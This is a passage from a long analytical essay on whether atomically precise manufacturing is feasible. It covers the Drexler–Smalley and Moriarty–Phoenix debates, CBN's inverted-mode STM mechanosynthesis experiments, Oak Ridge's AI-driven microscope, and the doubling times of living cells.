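2. Such a tool needs a liquid around it, and for known enzymes the liquid has to be water.
3. Chemistry in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium, titanium or most other materials of modern technology.
4. Therefore an assembler that works cannot build modern technology, and one that does without water depends on a chemistry nobody knows.

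If this objection were right, the argument about small groups would fail at its first premise, because a machine limited to the materials of living things could not build a drone's motor or computer. In 2001 Smalley had called the assembler impossible. He now allowed that a wet one might work but said it could not make much. The Foresight Institute called this a retreat. It was partly a return to his view of 1997, when an enzyme at the end of the finger had seemed to him the solution, though the part about water was new.

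Drexler denied the first premise, writing that nanofactories would contain no enzymes, living cells or swarms of nanobots. He argued that a machine could grip two molecules and hold them in the right relation to each other, as an enzyme does. Keeping the reactants apart from anything else they might react with would prevent most side reactions. The machine could also press them together in the best alignment while they vibrated more than a trillion times a second, giving them many chances to react. Where a reaction depended on its surroundings, designers could fix other chemical groups next to the reactive ones to imitate the effect of a solvent or a catalyst.

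He also denied that chemistry without water was unknown. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and carbon nanotubes by reactions in organic solvents or by chemical vapour deposition, in which a gas reacts and leaves a solid layer on a surface. This seems to fully answer Smalley's claim that such chemistry had "eluded us for centuries". Industry uses waterless chemistry every day, though without choosing where each molecule goes.

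The second premise was also false, as the Foresight Institute pointed out in *Is the Revolution Real?*. Zaks and Klibanov had reported in 1984 that many enzymes also work in water-free organic solvents. A few, including some that break down fats, can act on vapours with no liquid present. Klibanov wrote in 1993 that water is often a hindrance, because it promotes unwanted reactions and does not dissolve most of the compounds that interest organic chemists. Smalley was therefore wrong about a fact on which his new argument depended, although these findings do not show that an enzyme could build diamond.

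Drexler (2004), in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, pressed this advantage in a letter to the same magazine the following June. He wrote that he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Some readers had instead revived an older argument that thermodynamics might forbid precise manufacturing, and Drexler replied that this would count equally against crystals and living things. He invited critics to point to specific faults in the published designs. His evidence about scientists' views was anecdotal, but the water argument has rarely been defended since.

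### The reactions Drexler did not name

In his last letter, Smalley raised a better objection than his earlier ones about fingers and water. He accepted that a robot arm could push two molecules together and make them react, but wrote that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler had written that if some conditions gave the wrong product, one should choose other conditions or another product. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

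Smalley argued, as he had in a 1997 interview, that the atoms in a reaction have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and that an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot steer them along it. He compared using such an arm to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together.

Jones, although a sceptic himself, rejected this argument in the blog post *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*. He wrote that if it were right, ordinary chemistry would be impossible too. Nobody steers the atoms in a flask, yet the reaction usually works, because some arrangements of the atoms have much lower energy than others. If height represents energy, the starting molecules lie in one valley and the product in another, with a mountain pass between them. The atoms almost always go over the pass because every other route is higher. Fixing one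 molecule to a surface and holding the other leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong.

Jones also cited an experiment in which Hla and colleagues used the tip of an STM to turn two molecules of iodobenzene into one of biphenyl, by preparing the fragments, dragging them together and bonding them. They worked at 20 kelvin (about −253 °C), presumably to keep the molecules from drifting. Pushing alone was not enough for the reaction to happen, and they had to inject electrons from the tip. Even so, Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled the reaction out.

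Even so, side reactions can produce unwanted molecules. A chemist can tolerate these because a flask holds an enormous number of molecules and the unwanted ones can be discarded. When a machine builds a single object step by step, each mistake stays in the object unless the machine can find and repair it. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, which many chemists would consider a good yield, the chance of a hundred correct steps in a row is about 0.6 per cent.

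Drexler appealed to transition-state theory, the standard theory of reaction rates, and it gives an idea of what he needed. Suppose that a wanted and an unwanted reaction compete, and that they differ only in the height of their passes. Then the share of mistakes is about

e^(−ΔE / k_B T)

where ΔE is the difference in height and k_B T is the thermal energy that also sets how far an arm wobbles. At room temperature, one mistake in a billion requires a difference of about 0.54 electronvolts, roughly a seventh of the energy needed to break a single bond between two carbon atoms. With half that difference, the rate rises to about one in 32,000, and a block of a billion atoms would contain more than 30,000 faults.

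A difference of half an electronvolt is a reasonable requirement for one reaction, but every reaction in the factory would need it, against every competing reaction. Drexler wrote that "suitably chosen reactants" would make each step, repeated a million times a second, as reliable as a switching operation in a computer, and he referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the analysis. He did not work through what might go wrong with a particular reaction. The magazine printed a diagram of a carbon-placing reaction much like Merkle's beside his letter. That reaction would have been a good place to start, but neither man discussed it.

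Smalley meant his questions about damaged enzymes and error correction as chemistry, but Drexler thought they belonged to systems engineering and answered by describing conveyors, computers and spare machines. Smalley complained that Drexler had abandoned the discussion of real chemistry. Smalley also kept writing about a self-replicating nanobot, while Drexler was defending a desktop factory, so even a sound proof that nanobots are impossible would not have ruled out the factory.

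### Public fear and research money

Each man thought the other was doing harm. In October 2000 Smalley told *Chemical & Engineering News* that the country should not let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" frighten it away from nanotechnology. In his final letter in 2003, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children". He described a talk to about 700 school students near Houston, who had written essays beforehand. Of the 30 best essays, nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

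Drexler believed that the dangers were real. He wrote in April 2003 that denying them with false claims of impossibility was bound to fail and would expose Smalley's colleagues to a destructive backlash. He wanted the United States and its allies to pursue molecular manufacturing research vigorously because others might abuse the technology, and he said that failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament. He also repeatedly asked for an independent scientific review.

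The Foresight Institute complained that, by its count, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the government's research programme, had spent billions of dollars and allocated none of it directly to molecular manufacturing. None of the two dozen talks at the programme's 2003 conference dealt with the subject either, and Foresight added that the programme funded Smalley's research. Such funding doesn't show that his arguments were weak, and Foresight had its own cause to promote. But the dispute over money had a lasting effect on the evidence, because Smalley had more influence with research funders and few laboratories set out to test Drexler's ideas directly.

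### Moriarty asks for a recipe

A year after the magazine exchange, Moriarty took up the question that Smalley had raised and Drexler had not answered, in an eight-page letter to Chris Phoenix, then at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group focused on the policy problems of molecular manufacturing. Jones published the letter in December 2004 in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* on Soft Machines, and the full 56-page correspondence in January 2005. The correspondence explains the difficulties far better than anything Smalley wrote.

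Drexler and Smalley had a specific proposal to argue about. KurzweilAI's *How To Make a Nanodiamond* (2004) reproduces Freitas's plan for a tool to build diamond, which became the first known patent application on the subject. The tool's tip would be a small molecule that places two carbon atoms at a time. Freitas proposed standing this molecule on a surface and growing a diamond on top of it by chemical vapour deposition, to serve as a handle that a microscope could hold. The diamond would have to widen upwards from the molecule, like an inverted pyramid.

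Moriarty asked why the diamond should grow as an inverted pyramid. As Phoenix said, other researchers had grown diamonds from seed molecules, but they had not reported that shape. Phoenix replied that Freitas had a second method, lowering a broken probe tip onto the molecule and letting the two bond at random. Freitas had called the result an inferior tool because nobody could control the position, angle or number of the attached molecules very well. Moriarty thought this meant errors at least as wide as an atom in a tool meant to place atoms exactly.

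Moriarty also asked what would happen after the first reaction. Jones describes the basic procedure, or "machine code", that a nanofactory would need: remove the hydrogen cap from one point on a surface, fetch a building block, bond it there and replace the cap if necessary. Moriarty sketched seven steps that an experimenter might try. The microscope would have to remove hydrogen with one tool, put that tool down, pick up another and find the same spot again before it could add any carbon. Using two probes would avoid the change of tools, but he called it hopelessly optimistic to expect even that within five years. Experimenters would also have to work out how to reload the tools.

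He worried most about reliability. In a simulation, the carbon-placing tool had succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, a rate that gives about a one in ten million chance of ten successful placements in a row. The Nanofactory Collaboration's later study covered what could go wrong much more thoroughly, but it also consisted of calculations.

The fat-fingers problem returned in this correspondence in a form that is harder to dismiss. *Nanosystems* describes a reaction in which two tools approach the same carbon atom at right angles. One bonds to the carbon, which loosens its hydrogen, and the other pulls the hydrogen off. Moriarty objected that the tools and their mountings would collide, even if each tip had a radius of only one nanometre. Finney replied in the comments that Drexler had been describing a mature technology, so the bluntness of present-day tips was irrelevant. Moriarty answered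 that even with better equipment, the energies of a tip's surfaces would limit the shapes it could take. His version of the problem requires room for only two tools, rather than for a finger on every atom as Smalley's did, and whether they fit depends on the particular tools.

According to Moriarty, Drexler replied to this criticism that the reaction was not fundamental and that one could choose another. This is reasonable once or twice, but Jones objected that each discarded option leaves fewer to choose from and takes the project further from a machine that can build almost anything. Moriarty listed some of the conditions that a suitable material must meet, and they rule out most of the periodic table. The material needs strong bonds that point in fixed directions, atoms that do not drift across the surface, and almost no spare bonds where they are not wanted.

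But a nanofactory might not need most of the periodic table. Moriarty accepted that a limited number of steps should be possible on a well-chosen surface, such as hydrogen-covered diamond or hydrogen-covered silicon. He later told IEEE Spectrum, in *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, that Drexler had made a "careful and clever choice" of system in *Nanosystems*, but he disputed the claim that the method would extend to every other material. That claim matters less to the risk of a coup than it did to the two physicists, because a short list of reactions would be enough if it could produce useful weapons and all the parts of another nanofactory. Nobody in the correspondence showed that such a list exists, and Moriarty, who ended the exchange more sceptical than he began it, warned that one successful cycle would not "open the flood gates".

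Phoenix and Moriarty also disagreed about how much engineers can design before they know the reactions. Phoenix, a software developer by training, treated the chemistry as a layer to fill in later, much as a programmer can ignore the transistors. He argued that properties such as mass and strength become predictable above a few nanometres. Moriarty and Jones replied that the chemistry determines the surfaces of the finished parts, and therefore how the parts slide and join. If they are right, a nanofactory's performance figures could change a great deal once someone chose real reactions.

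Phoenix said afterwards that he had probably given ground too easily and was not sure the outlook for Freitas's tool was so bleak. Jones thought the plan would probably not work in its original form, and that predictions of a nanofactory within a few years were not credible. Moriarty and Freitas agreed to keep discussing the experiments privately as collaborators. Moriarty said he would try one or two steps in his own laboratory if someone found a plausible mechanism.

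### What argument alone could settle

Smalley ended his side of the exchange by telling Drexler that his failure to provide a working strategy was an implicit admission that the idea could not work. Freitas and Merkle instead placed the burden of proof on critics. They wrote that one feasible design would prove an assembler possible, whereas a critic who calls it impossible has to rule out every conceivable design. They are right about the logic, and Smalley's general arguments failed so easily because a single counterexample was enough to refute each one. But nobody had presented a feasible design either, at least not one with every reaction specified and tested.

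Neither side could calculate how many reactions work, how often each one fails or whether a machine can detect the failures. The advocates' predicted dates for success have not been very accurate. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle suggested, by analogy with the history of larger replicating machines, that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They added that the schedule depended more on money than on technical difficulty, and since little money came, the missed date is only weak evidence about the difficulty. Experimenters did not begin to run sequences of the kind Moriarty had asked for until the 2020s. They used hydrogen-covered silicon, one of the two surfaces he had picked out.

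## What laboratories can now build with atomic precision

In 1989, thirty years after Feynman's talk, the IBM physicist Don Eigler used an STM to arrange 35 individual xenon atoms into the letters "IBM" on a nickel surface. He and Erhard Schweizer published the method in 1990. But xenon hardly bonds to anything, so the microscope could drag the atoms across the very cold metal without making or breaking a strong chemical bond.

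Machine parts need strong bonds. Experimenters learned to break these with electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope. They now use this technique to knock hydrogen atoms off silicon, an important step in making experimental electronic devices, including single-atom transistors. To fill the gap, they usually let in a gas and wait for one of its molecules to land there. They can choose where the molecule lands but not the angle at which it arrives. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that this method has placed only a few elements, such as phosphorus and arsenic, with atomic precision.

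The microscope's tip is also a problem. Its last few atoms act on the surface, but the experimenter rarely knows how they are arranged, and touching the surface can rearrange them. Barrera's team at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with some Canadian government funding, solved this by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Freitas and Merkle, who had spent two decades defending mechanosynthesis in theoretical work, co-authored the company's experimental work.

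### A microscope the wrong way round

An ordinary STM moves a sharp tip over a flat surface, but in CBN's inverted-mode STM the moving part has a flat end and the sharp points stand on the surface below. The moving part is a silicon chip three millimetres square, with a pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre high. Heating the chip to 1,200 °C for five minutes cleans and blunts the pyramid's point, leaving a flat terrace of crystalline silicon, tens of nanometres across, where the building happens.

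The sharp points are molecules designed by CBN's chemists. Each has a stiff cage in the middle, like a fragment of diamond with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs extend from the cage and bond to the silicon below, holding some of the molecules upright. Two carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom form the top. When the chip passes over an upright molecule, the current flows through the molecule's head, which is far sharper than the chip, so the microscope produces an image of the chip. Moving the chip over another molecule gives a second image of the same part of the chip, as if the operator had changed tips.

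Adding two carbon atoms to a chip covered in hydrogen takes seven steps.

1. The operator finds an upright molecule, which gives a clear image, and chooses a spot on the chip.
2. Pulses of voltage knock two hydrogen atoms off that spot, leaving two silicon atoms with a spare bond each.
3. Away from the spot, a higher voltage knocks the iodine off the molecule and exposes the reactive pair of carbon atoms.
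4. The operator lines up the carbon pair with the gap in the hydrogen and sets the voltage to zero.
5. The chip moves towards the molecule and back again, going 50 picometres (a twentieth of a nanometre) deeper each time. The microscope takes an image after each approach.
6. At some depth, the carbon bonds to the silicon. As the chip pulls away, the bond between the carbon and the germanium breaks, and the carbon pair settles across the gap.
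7. The operator moves the chip over a fresh molecule, which provides an image of the result and can then serve as the tool for the next addition.

All this takes place in a very high vacuum at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C).

With no voltage across the gap, only the movement of the chip can drive the reaction. When Hla's group joined two molecules with an STM, pushing was not enough, so they had to inject electrons. Barrera and colleagues calculated why pushing is enough here, using a simpler reaction in which the exposed carbon takes one hydrogen atom off the chip. While the chip is some way off, the energy barrier to this transfer is about 1.2 electronvolts, more than 3,000 times the thermal energy at 4 kelvin, so the hydrogen stays on the chip. As the chip comes closer, the barrier shrinks and eventually disappears, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon, where its energy is about 2 electronvolts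 lower. The team tried this 28 times and it worked 27 times.

### Two carbon atoms at a time

Removing atoms is useful, but a factory has to add them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the seven steps to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on the chip. In one demonstration they arranged nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in an X. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

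The researchers also built on carbon pairs they had already placed. When they aimed a tool at one of these pairs instead of at bare silicon, the new pair bonded to the old one, which came partly loose from the chip. This produced a chain of four carbon atoms with both ends attached to the silicon, a structure nobody had reported before. This result matters most for molecular manufacturing because it means the product of one operation can be the starting point for another.

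Cowie's team measured how reliably they could do this with a sequence of four operations: place one pair, place another beside it, extend one of them into a four-carbon chain, then extend the other. The first three operations each succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts. The fourth succeeded in 84 per cent, but with only 32 attempts the true rate could be anywhere from 68 to 93 per cent. Each attempt counted started from a site that was already correct, so these rates leave out the work of preparing the site and the tool.

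Out of 351 operations, the tool took a hydrogen atom off the chip nine times when it should have left carbon behind, and eleven other outcomes were one-offs that the team could not explain. Only the last operation produced the same wrong structure more than once. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the incoming carbon may have bonded to the neighbouring finished chain, either on arrival or while settling into place. If so, operations will tend to get harder as a structure fills up, because each new piece will have more neighbours to react with.

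The team calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool and its new bond to the chip are almost equally strong, at 5.20 and 5.14 electronvolts. If anything, those figures suggest that the carbon should have stayed on the tool, but it nearly always stayed on the chip.

The tool's reliability also turned out to depend heavily on the hydrogen covering. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, where every surface atom is ready to react. It deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip, and even a successfully deposited carbon pair could settle in any of three arrangements. This limited the team to planned sequences of about five operations. At a 54 per cent success rate, five deposits in a row would succeed about one time in twenty.

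Blue's team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon every time. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool took silicon off the chip in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, which cheap liquid nitrogen can maintain. They used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size. Some operations also dislodged a neighbouring silicon atom and left it on the surface, and in one example the team spotted the stray atom and removed it with another tool.

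| Operation | Source | Temperature | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 4 K | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
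| Extend the other pair to four carbons | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | Blue and colleagues | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | Blue and colleagues | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% |

An STM image does not directly show which atoms have bonded to which. CBN's researchers infer this by comparing their images with simulated ones, and by noting how the tool's image of the chip changes once it has gained or lost atoms. The evidence for the main structures looks good, since several independent signs agree. But all of it comes from one company, which has filed patents on the method and treats the data behind Blue's paper as proprietary.

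### What is left of Smalley's objections

CBN's tool has one working end, which moves straight towards the chip and back. Existing bonds hold the surrounding atoms in place, as Freitas and Merkle predicted, so the tool doesn't need the separate finger for every nearby atom that Smalley's fat-fingers argument assumed. On hydrogen-covered silicon, the tool releases its load more than nine times in ten, whereas Smalley's sticky-fingers argument was that a tool would often be unable to let go. The experiments take place in a vacuum, which contradicts Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry of this kind needs water.

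Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay from a cryonics publication, concludes that in these limited systems the two finger problems have proved to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". Cryonicists have a reason to favor this conclusion, since they preserve the dead in the hope that something like molecular manufacturing will one day repair them, but it is right. Researchers turned a tool that removed silicon some of the time into one that did it every time, mainly by swapping one atom, which is a good example of what Drexler meant by suitably chosen reactants.

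Smalley's last objection, that only a very few reactions would work reliably, has held up better. CBN has demonstrated only four kinds of reaction with its tools: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, attaching carbon to silicon and attaching carbon to carbon. The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan for building diamond uses nine tools and 65 reaction sequences, and none of CBN's experiments has made diamond.

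The experiments also address Moriarty's worry about finding the same spot again after changing tools. In the inverted microscope, the operator only has to slide the chip across to the next molecule, whose image shows where the spot is. Moriarty's question about reloading the tools remains open, because CBN uses each molecule only once.

### Oak Ridge's automated microscope

CBN's papers give success rates but not speeds. The best recent figures on speed come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system there that controls an ordinary STM to move carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface at 9.7 kelvin. An image-recognition model finds the molecules, a second program assigns each one to a target, and a third, which learns by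 trial and reward, chooses the voltage, current and speed for each push. The third program receives up to 10 points for moving a molecule closer to its target and 100 for getting it there.

The system arranged 37 molecules in a regular pattern that makes the electrons at the copper surface behave as they do in graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. The team confirmed this by measuring the electrons' energies. According to the laboratory's announcement, published by AZoNano as *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), the job took about 900 attempts over 25 hours. Each attempt took roughly a minute, so the attempts filled about 15 hours and other tasks took the rest. On average, each molecule took 24 attempts and 40 minutes.

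The announcement also opens by claiming that the AI worked for more than 25 hours "without a human operator", which is not quite true. It later describes the process as semi-automated, because a person must occasionally repair the tip. Narasimha and colleagues say that such a repair was needed while the system was building the 37-molecule pattern. They also had to retrain the model beforehand because they had fitted a new tip. CBN's method was designed to avoid such tip problems.

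Stroscio, Celotta and colleagues (2014) had already used path-planning software to build structures from atoms and molecules without a person placing each one. Oak Ridge added a system that learns good settings for itself, which should save a lot of skilled labour. This is not mechanosynthesis, because the molecules slide across the metal and never bond to one another. In a smaller trial structure, the system counted a molecule as correctly placed if it was within 0.3 nanometres of its target, twice the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

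### The soft route

CBN is following what people in the field call the hard route to atomically precise manufacturing, which starts from scanning probes and stiff solids. The soft route starts from DNA, proteins and other molecules that assemble themselves in water, as the machinery of living cells does. Drexler proposed designing proteins as a starting point in a 1981 paper.

DNA origami is the best-known example. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology mixed a long strand of viral DNA with more than 200 short ones, each designed to stick to particular parts of the long strand and pull them together. This folded the long strand into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, including a smiley face. A single drop contained billions of these shapes. Others have since made three-dimensional shapes and simple moving arms from DNA.

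Proteins are harder to design but can do more. By 2016 David Baker's group at the University of Washington had designed proteins that assembled into hollow shells with 120 parts, and AI has since made this kind of design much easier. The group has also made protein axles and rotors that fit together, although nothing made them turn in one direction.

Chemists have built smaller machines by ordinary synthesis, and three of the pioneers won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. One of them, Ben Feringa, made a molecule that turns steadily in one direction under light. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a ring that moves along a molecular thread, picking up three amino acids and joining them in order. This crude artificial ribosome takes hours to make each bond, whereas a bacterial ribosome adds more than ten amino acids a second.

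In the soft route, chemists make an enormous number of copies at once, and some of the products already move. The hard route is weakest in these two areas. But the soft route's products are mostly flexible, and many of them need water, so they cannot simply replace the stiff parts in a nanofactory. They might still help to build the first hard tools, which is how Drexler hoped to use them.

### How large the gap is

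Someone who started with a prepared chip would complete the eight-carbon pattern in Cowie's sequence without a mistake about 70 per cent of the time, the product of the four success rates (0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844). If every operation worked 93 per cent of the time, nine in a row, as in the X, would succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts.

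A nanofactory needs far longer runs, and if it builds blocks of a billion atoms, it needs an error rate of around one in a billion. A rate of seven in a hundred is 70 million times higher.

If CBN's operators could find and fix nine out of ten mistakes, the error rate would fall from 7 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and a hundred operations would all succeed about half the time. They can already inspect the chip after each step, and removing the stray silicon atom showed that some repairs are possible. But repair alone could not make a billion-atom block feasible, because the system could miss no more than one mistake in 70 million, so the chemistry also has to get much better.

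Nobody could measure such a low error rate with present equipment. The redesigned tool's 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a reaction fails less than once in a billion attempts, an experimenter would need about three billion successes in a row, which would take 5,700 years at one attempt a minute.

The gap in speed is about as large. Drexler's assembler needed a billion operations to copy itself. The copying-time formula, t = N / f, gives these times at different speeds.

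| Speed | Time for a billion operations |
|---|---|
| A million a second, as Drexler assumed | 17 minutes |
| One a minute, the time for one push at Oak Ridge | 1,900 years |
| One every 40 minutes, the time Oak Ridge needed to get one molecule into place | 77,000 years |

These figures are probably too optimistic for the hard route, since pushing a molecule across copper is simpler than CBN's seven steps. But CBN's tool delivers two atoms at a time, which would halve the number of operations. Drexler's minimal assembler of 20 million atoms would then take 19 years to build at one operation a minute, assuming the chemistry worked every time and someone had a complete design.

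Some of the slowness comes from the equipment. The bond itself forms almost instantly, and most of the minute that each operation takes is spent moving large parts and taking images. A nanometre-scale arm with reliable reactions would not need to take an image after every step. Present speeds are therefore weak evidence of how fast a finished nanofactory could run, but they do indicate how hard it would be to build the first one. A group would need about 1,900 of these microscopes, working day and night, to carry out a billion operations in a year. Each would need its own vacuum and cooling, and such a laboratory would be hard to hide.

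These experiments also differ from a nanofactory in that they were done at very low temperatures. An arm's thermal wobble is proportional to the square root of the temperature, so at 4 kelvin it is less than an eighth of its size at room temperature. The cold also keeps loose molecules from drifting into the work. The removal of silicon at 77 kelvin is encouraging, but that is still −196 °C, and the results for adding carbon are all from 4 kelvin. A factory could in principle run that cold, but removing hundreds of kilowatts of waste heat at such temperatures would be very expensive.

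### What CBN has not yet built

CBN has not made a three-dimensional solid, although its work extends beyond a flat pattern, since the four-carbon chains rise a little from the chip and removing silicon can cut into the chip. Each carbon atom in a chain has only two neighbours, whereas each one inside a diamond has four, so making the chains longer would not turn them into diamond. Making diamond would take reactions that join chains side by side and close them into rings, probably with other tools to add and remove hydrogen along the way.

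CBN has not made any moving parts either. A bearing needs two separate pieces with smooth surfaces and a precise fit, and everything CBN has placed so far is stuck to the chip. Nobody has yet built a diamondoid gear, so Jones's doubts about friction and about whether small parts would keep their shape remain untested.

The experiments also do not show parallel operation, and a nanofactory needs trillions of devices working together. The chip carries many possible building sites and the surface below it carries many tools, but the operator works with one pair at a time. Using several tools at once would require each to be in exactly the right position, and at present the molecules land at random.

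The argument about small groups depends mainly on tools that make tools. CBN's chemists make the tool molecules in ordinary glassware, its engineers etch the chips from commercial silicon wafers, and the microscope is a large custom-built instrument. All three rely on the industrial base that a nanofactory is supposed to replace. Faster microscopes and better yields would let CBN make more carbon patterns, but production would grow exponentially only if those patterns could help make the next tool.

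## What the growth of living things proves about replication speed

Living cells have been making their own tools for billions of years, whereas CBN's carbon patterns cannot help to make the next tool. A bacterium takes in food, builds a second set of its molecular machinery and splits in two. The fastest known species does this in under ten minutes. This growth rate is the best evidence for the third premise of the argument about small groups, that the machines could multiply fast. Unlike the figures in *Nanosystems*, it has been measured.

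An existence proof is an argument that something is possible because an instance of it already exists. The one from biology goes as follows.

1. The working parts of a cell are molecular machines.
2. Some cells build complete copies of themselves from simple inputs in minutes to hours.
3. Anything that happens is physically possible.
4. Therefore the laws of physics allow molecular machines to copy themselves in minutes to hours.

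The argument is sound, although "simple inputs" needs some qualification. But its conclusion is modest. A small group would need a machine that copies itself this fast, runs on common chemicals and electricity, and makes drones, and someone would have to design it. Cells may be good evidence that one of these requirements can be met but no evidence that another can.

### How fast organisms double

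The marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* has the shortest recorded doubling time. According to *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering*, a review of potential industrial microbes, it doubles in 9.8 minutes at 37 °C in a broth of brain and heart extract with sea salt. With a different mix of salts, it takes 15 minutes. The gut bacterium *E. coli* takes about 40 minutes at the same temperature, or 20 with particular nutrients, according to *The Essential Role Of Ribosomal Feedback In Bacterial Cell Growth* (2026).

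Organisms that live on light grow more slowly. Binder (2026), in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a doubling time of a couple of hours for the fastest microalgae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that photosynthesise). The Salk Institute (2021) describes the tiny duckweed *Wolffia* as the fastest-growing plant known. Published doubling times for duckweeds range from 1.34 to 4.54 days.

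| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | 9.8 minutes | Rich broth with sea salt, 37 °C |
| *E. coli* | 20 to 40 minutes | 37 °C, depending on nutrients |
| Fastest microalgae and cyanobacteria | A couple of hours | Good conditions |
| JCVI-syn3.0, a minimal synthetic cell | 2 to 3 hours | Medium that supplies complex nutrients |
| Fruit flies | About a day | 29 °C, if every egg survives |
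| Duckweeds | 1.3 to 4.5 days | Varies with the species and strain |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Good conditions |

The fastest organisms in the table grow on complex inputs that other living things had to make first, such as the amino acids and vitamins in brain and heart extract. The minimal cell cannot make many of its essential ingredients and has to take them in from outside, according to *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells*. Algae come closest to using the inputs of a nanofactory, since they need little more than light, water, carbon dioxide and minerals.

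Abner, Šverns and colleagues (2023), in *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems*, modelled a stripped-down cell to calculate how fast it could possibly double. If the surroundings supply all its building blocks, it can double in 936 seconds, or about 16 minutes. If it has to make them itself, mostly from sugar, it needs about 2,470 seconds, or 41 minutes, because each extra chemical step needs its own enzyme, which the cell also has to copy. In the model, a pathway for making amino acids adds ten minutes, at roughly three seconds a step.

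A nanofactory, too, would need machinery to turn its feedstock into loaded tools, because propane and acetylene are simpler than sugar. It would have to copy that machinery in every generation. Abner and colleagues also found that a cell's doubling time depends more on how many kinds of component the cell has than on its total number of components. The number of kinds in a nanofactory made largely of molecular mills is still unknown.

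### From one cell to a kilogram

A typical bacterium weighs about 10^-15 kilograms. If it doubles every 20 minutes, its descendants reach a kilogram after about 50 doublings (2^50 is roughly 1.1 × 10^15), which takes just under 17 hours. Twenty more doublings would bring them to a thousand tonnes within a day, and after 44 hours they would weigh as much as the Earth.

Real cultures stop long before this because each doubling uses as much food as all the earlier ones combined. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) gives a typical growth yield of a ten-thousandth of a gram of new cells per joule. At that yield, growing from half a kilogram of dry cells to a kilogram takes 5 million joules. Doing so in 20 minutes requires supplying chemical energy at more than 4 kilowatts, spread evenly among all the cells in the tank.

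Oxygen often runs short before food does. Warm water in contact with air holds only about 7 milligrams of oxygen per litre, and a dense culture can use that up in about a minute unless someone keeps pumping air through. Waste products such as acids also build up. Even for the fastest-growing organism on record, experimenters have reported doublings in under ten minutes only for short periods and mainly in rich broths, according to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*.

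Outside the laboratory, food supply usually limits how fast cells multiply. Mehta and Kondev estimate that bacteria deep in the ocean crust, which live on traces of dissolved hydrogen, take between 1 and 100 years to double. The upper figure is about five million times the doubling time of *Vibrio natriegens*, although both kinds of cell use much the same machinery. Rapid growth may even be a disadvantage in the wild. *Vibrio natriegens* does not dominate the waters it comes from, and *On the physiology of Vibrio natriegens* compares it with a slower relative to see whether fast growth has drawbacks, such as a higher death rate.

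A doubling time therefore describes a machine together with its supplies, and this would be as true of a nanofactory as of a bacterium.

### How fast a ribosome can copy itself

A cell can clear most bottlenecks by making more of whatever is scarce, as it does when copying DNA. *E. coli* copies its chromosome in two directions at once, each at about 1,000 letters a second according to the Max Planck Society's *Cell division at record speed*. At that rate, copying all 4.6 million letters takes nearly 40 minutes. The bacterium can still double in 20 minutes because it starts the next round of copying before the last has finished, so each daughter inherits a chromosome that is already partly copied.

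Ribosomes are the exception. Belliveau and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth*, point out that a ribosome's own proteins contain about 7,500 amino acids, and that a ribosome joins about 15 amino acids a second. It therefore needs about 500 seconds to make the protein for one more ribosome. Adding ribosomes does not shorten this time, because each added ribosome must also be copied. The 500 seconds comes from the same formula as the assembler's copying time, t = N / f, with N = 7,500 and f = 15.

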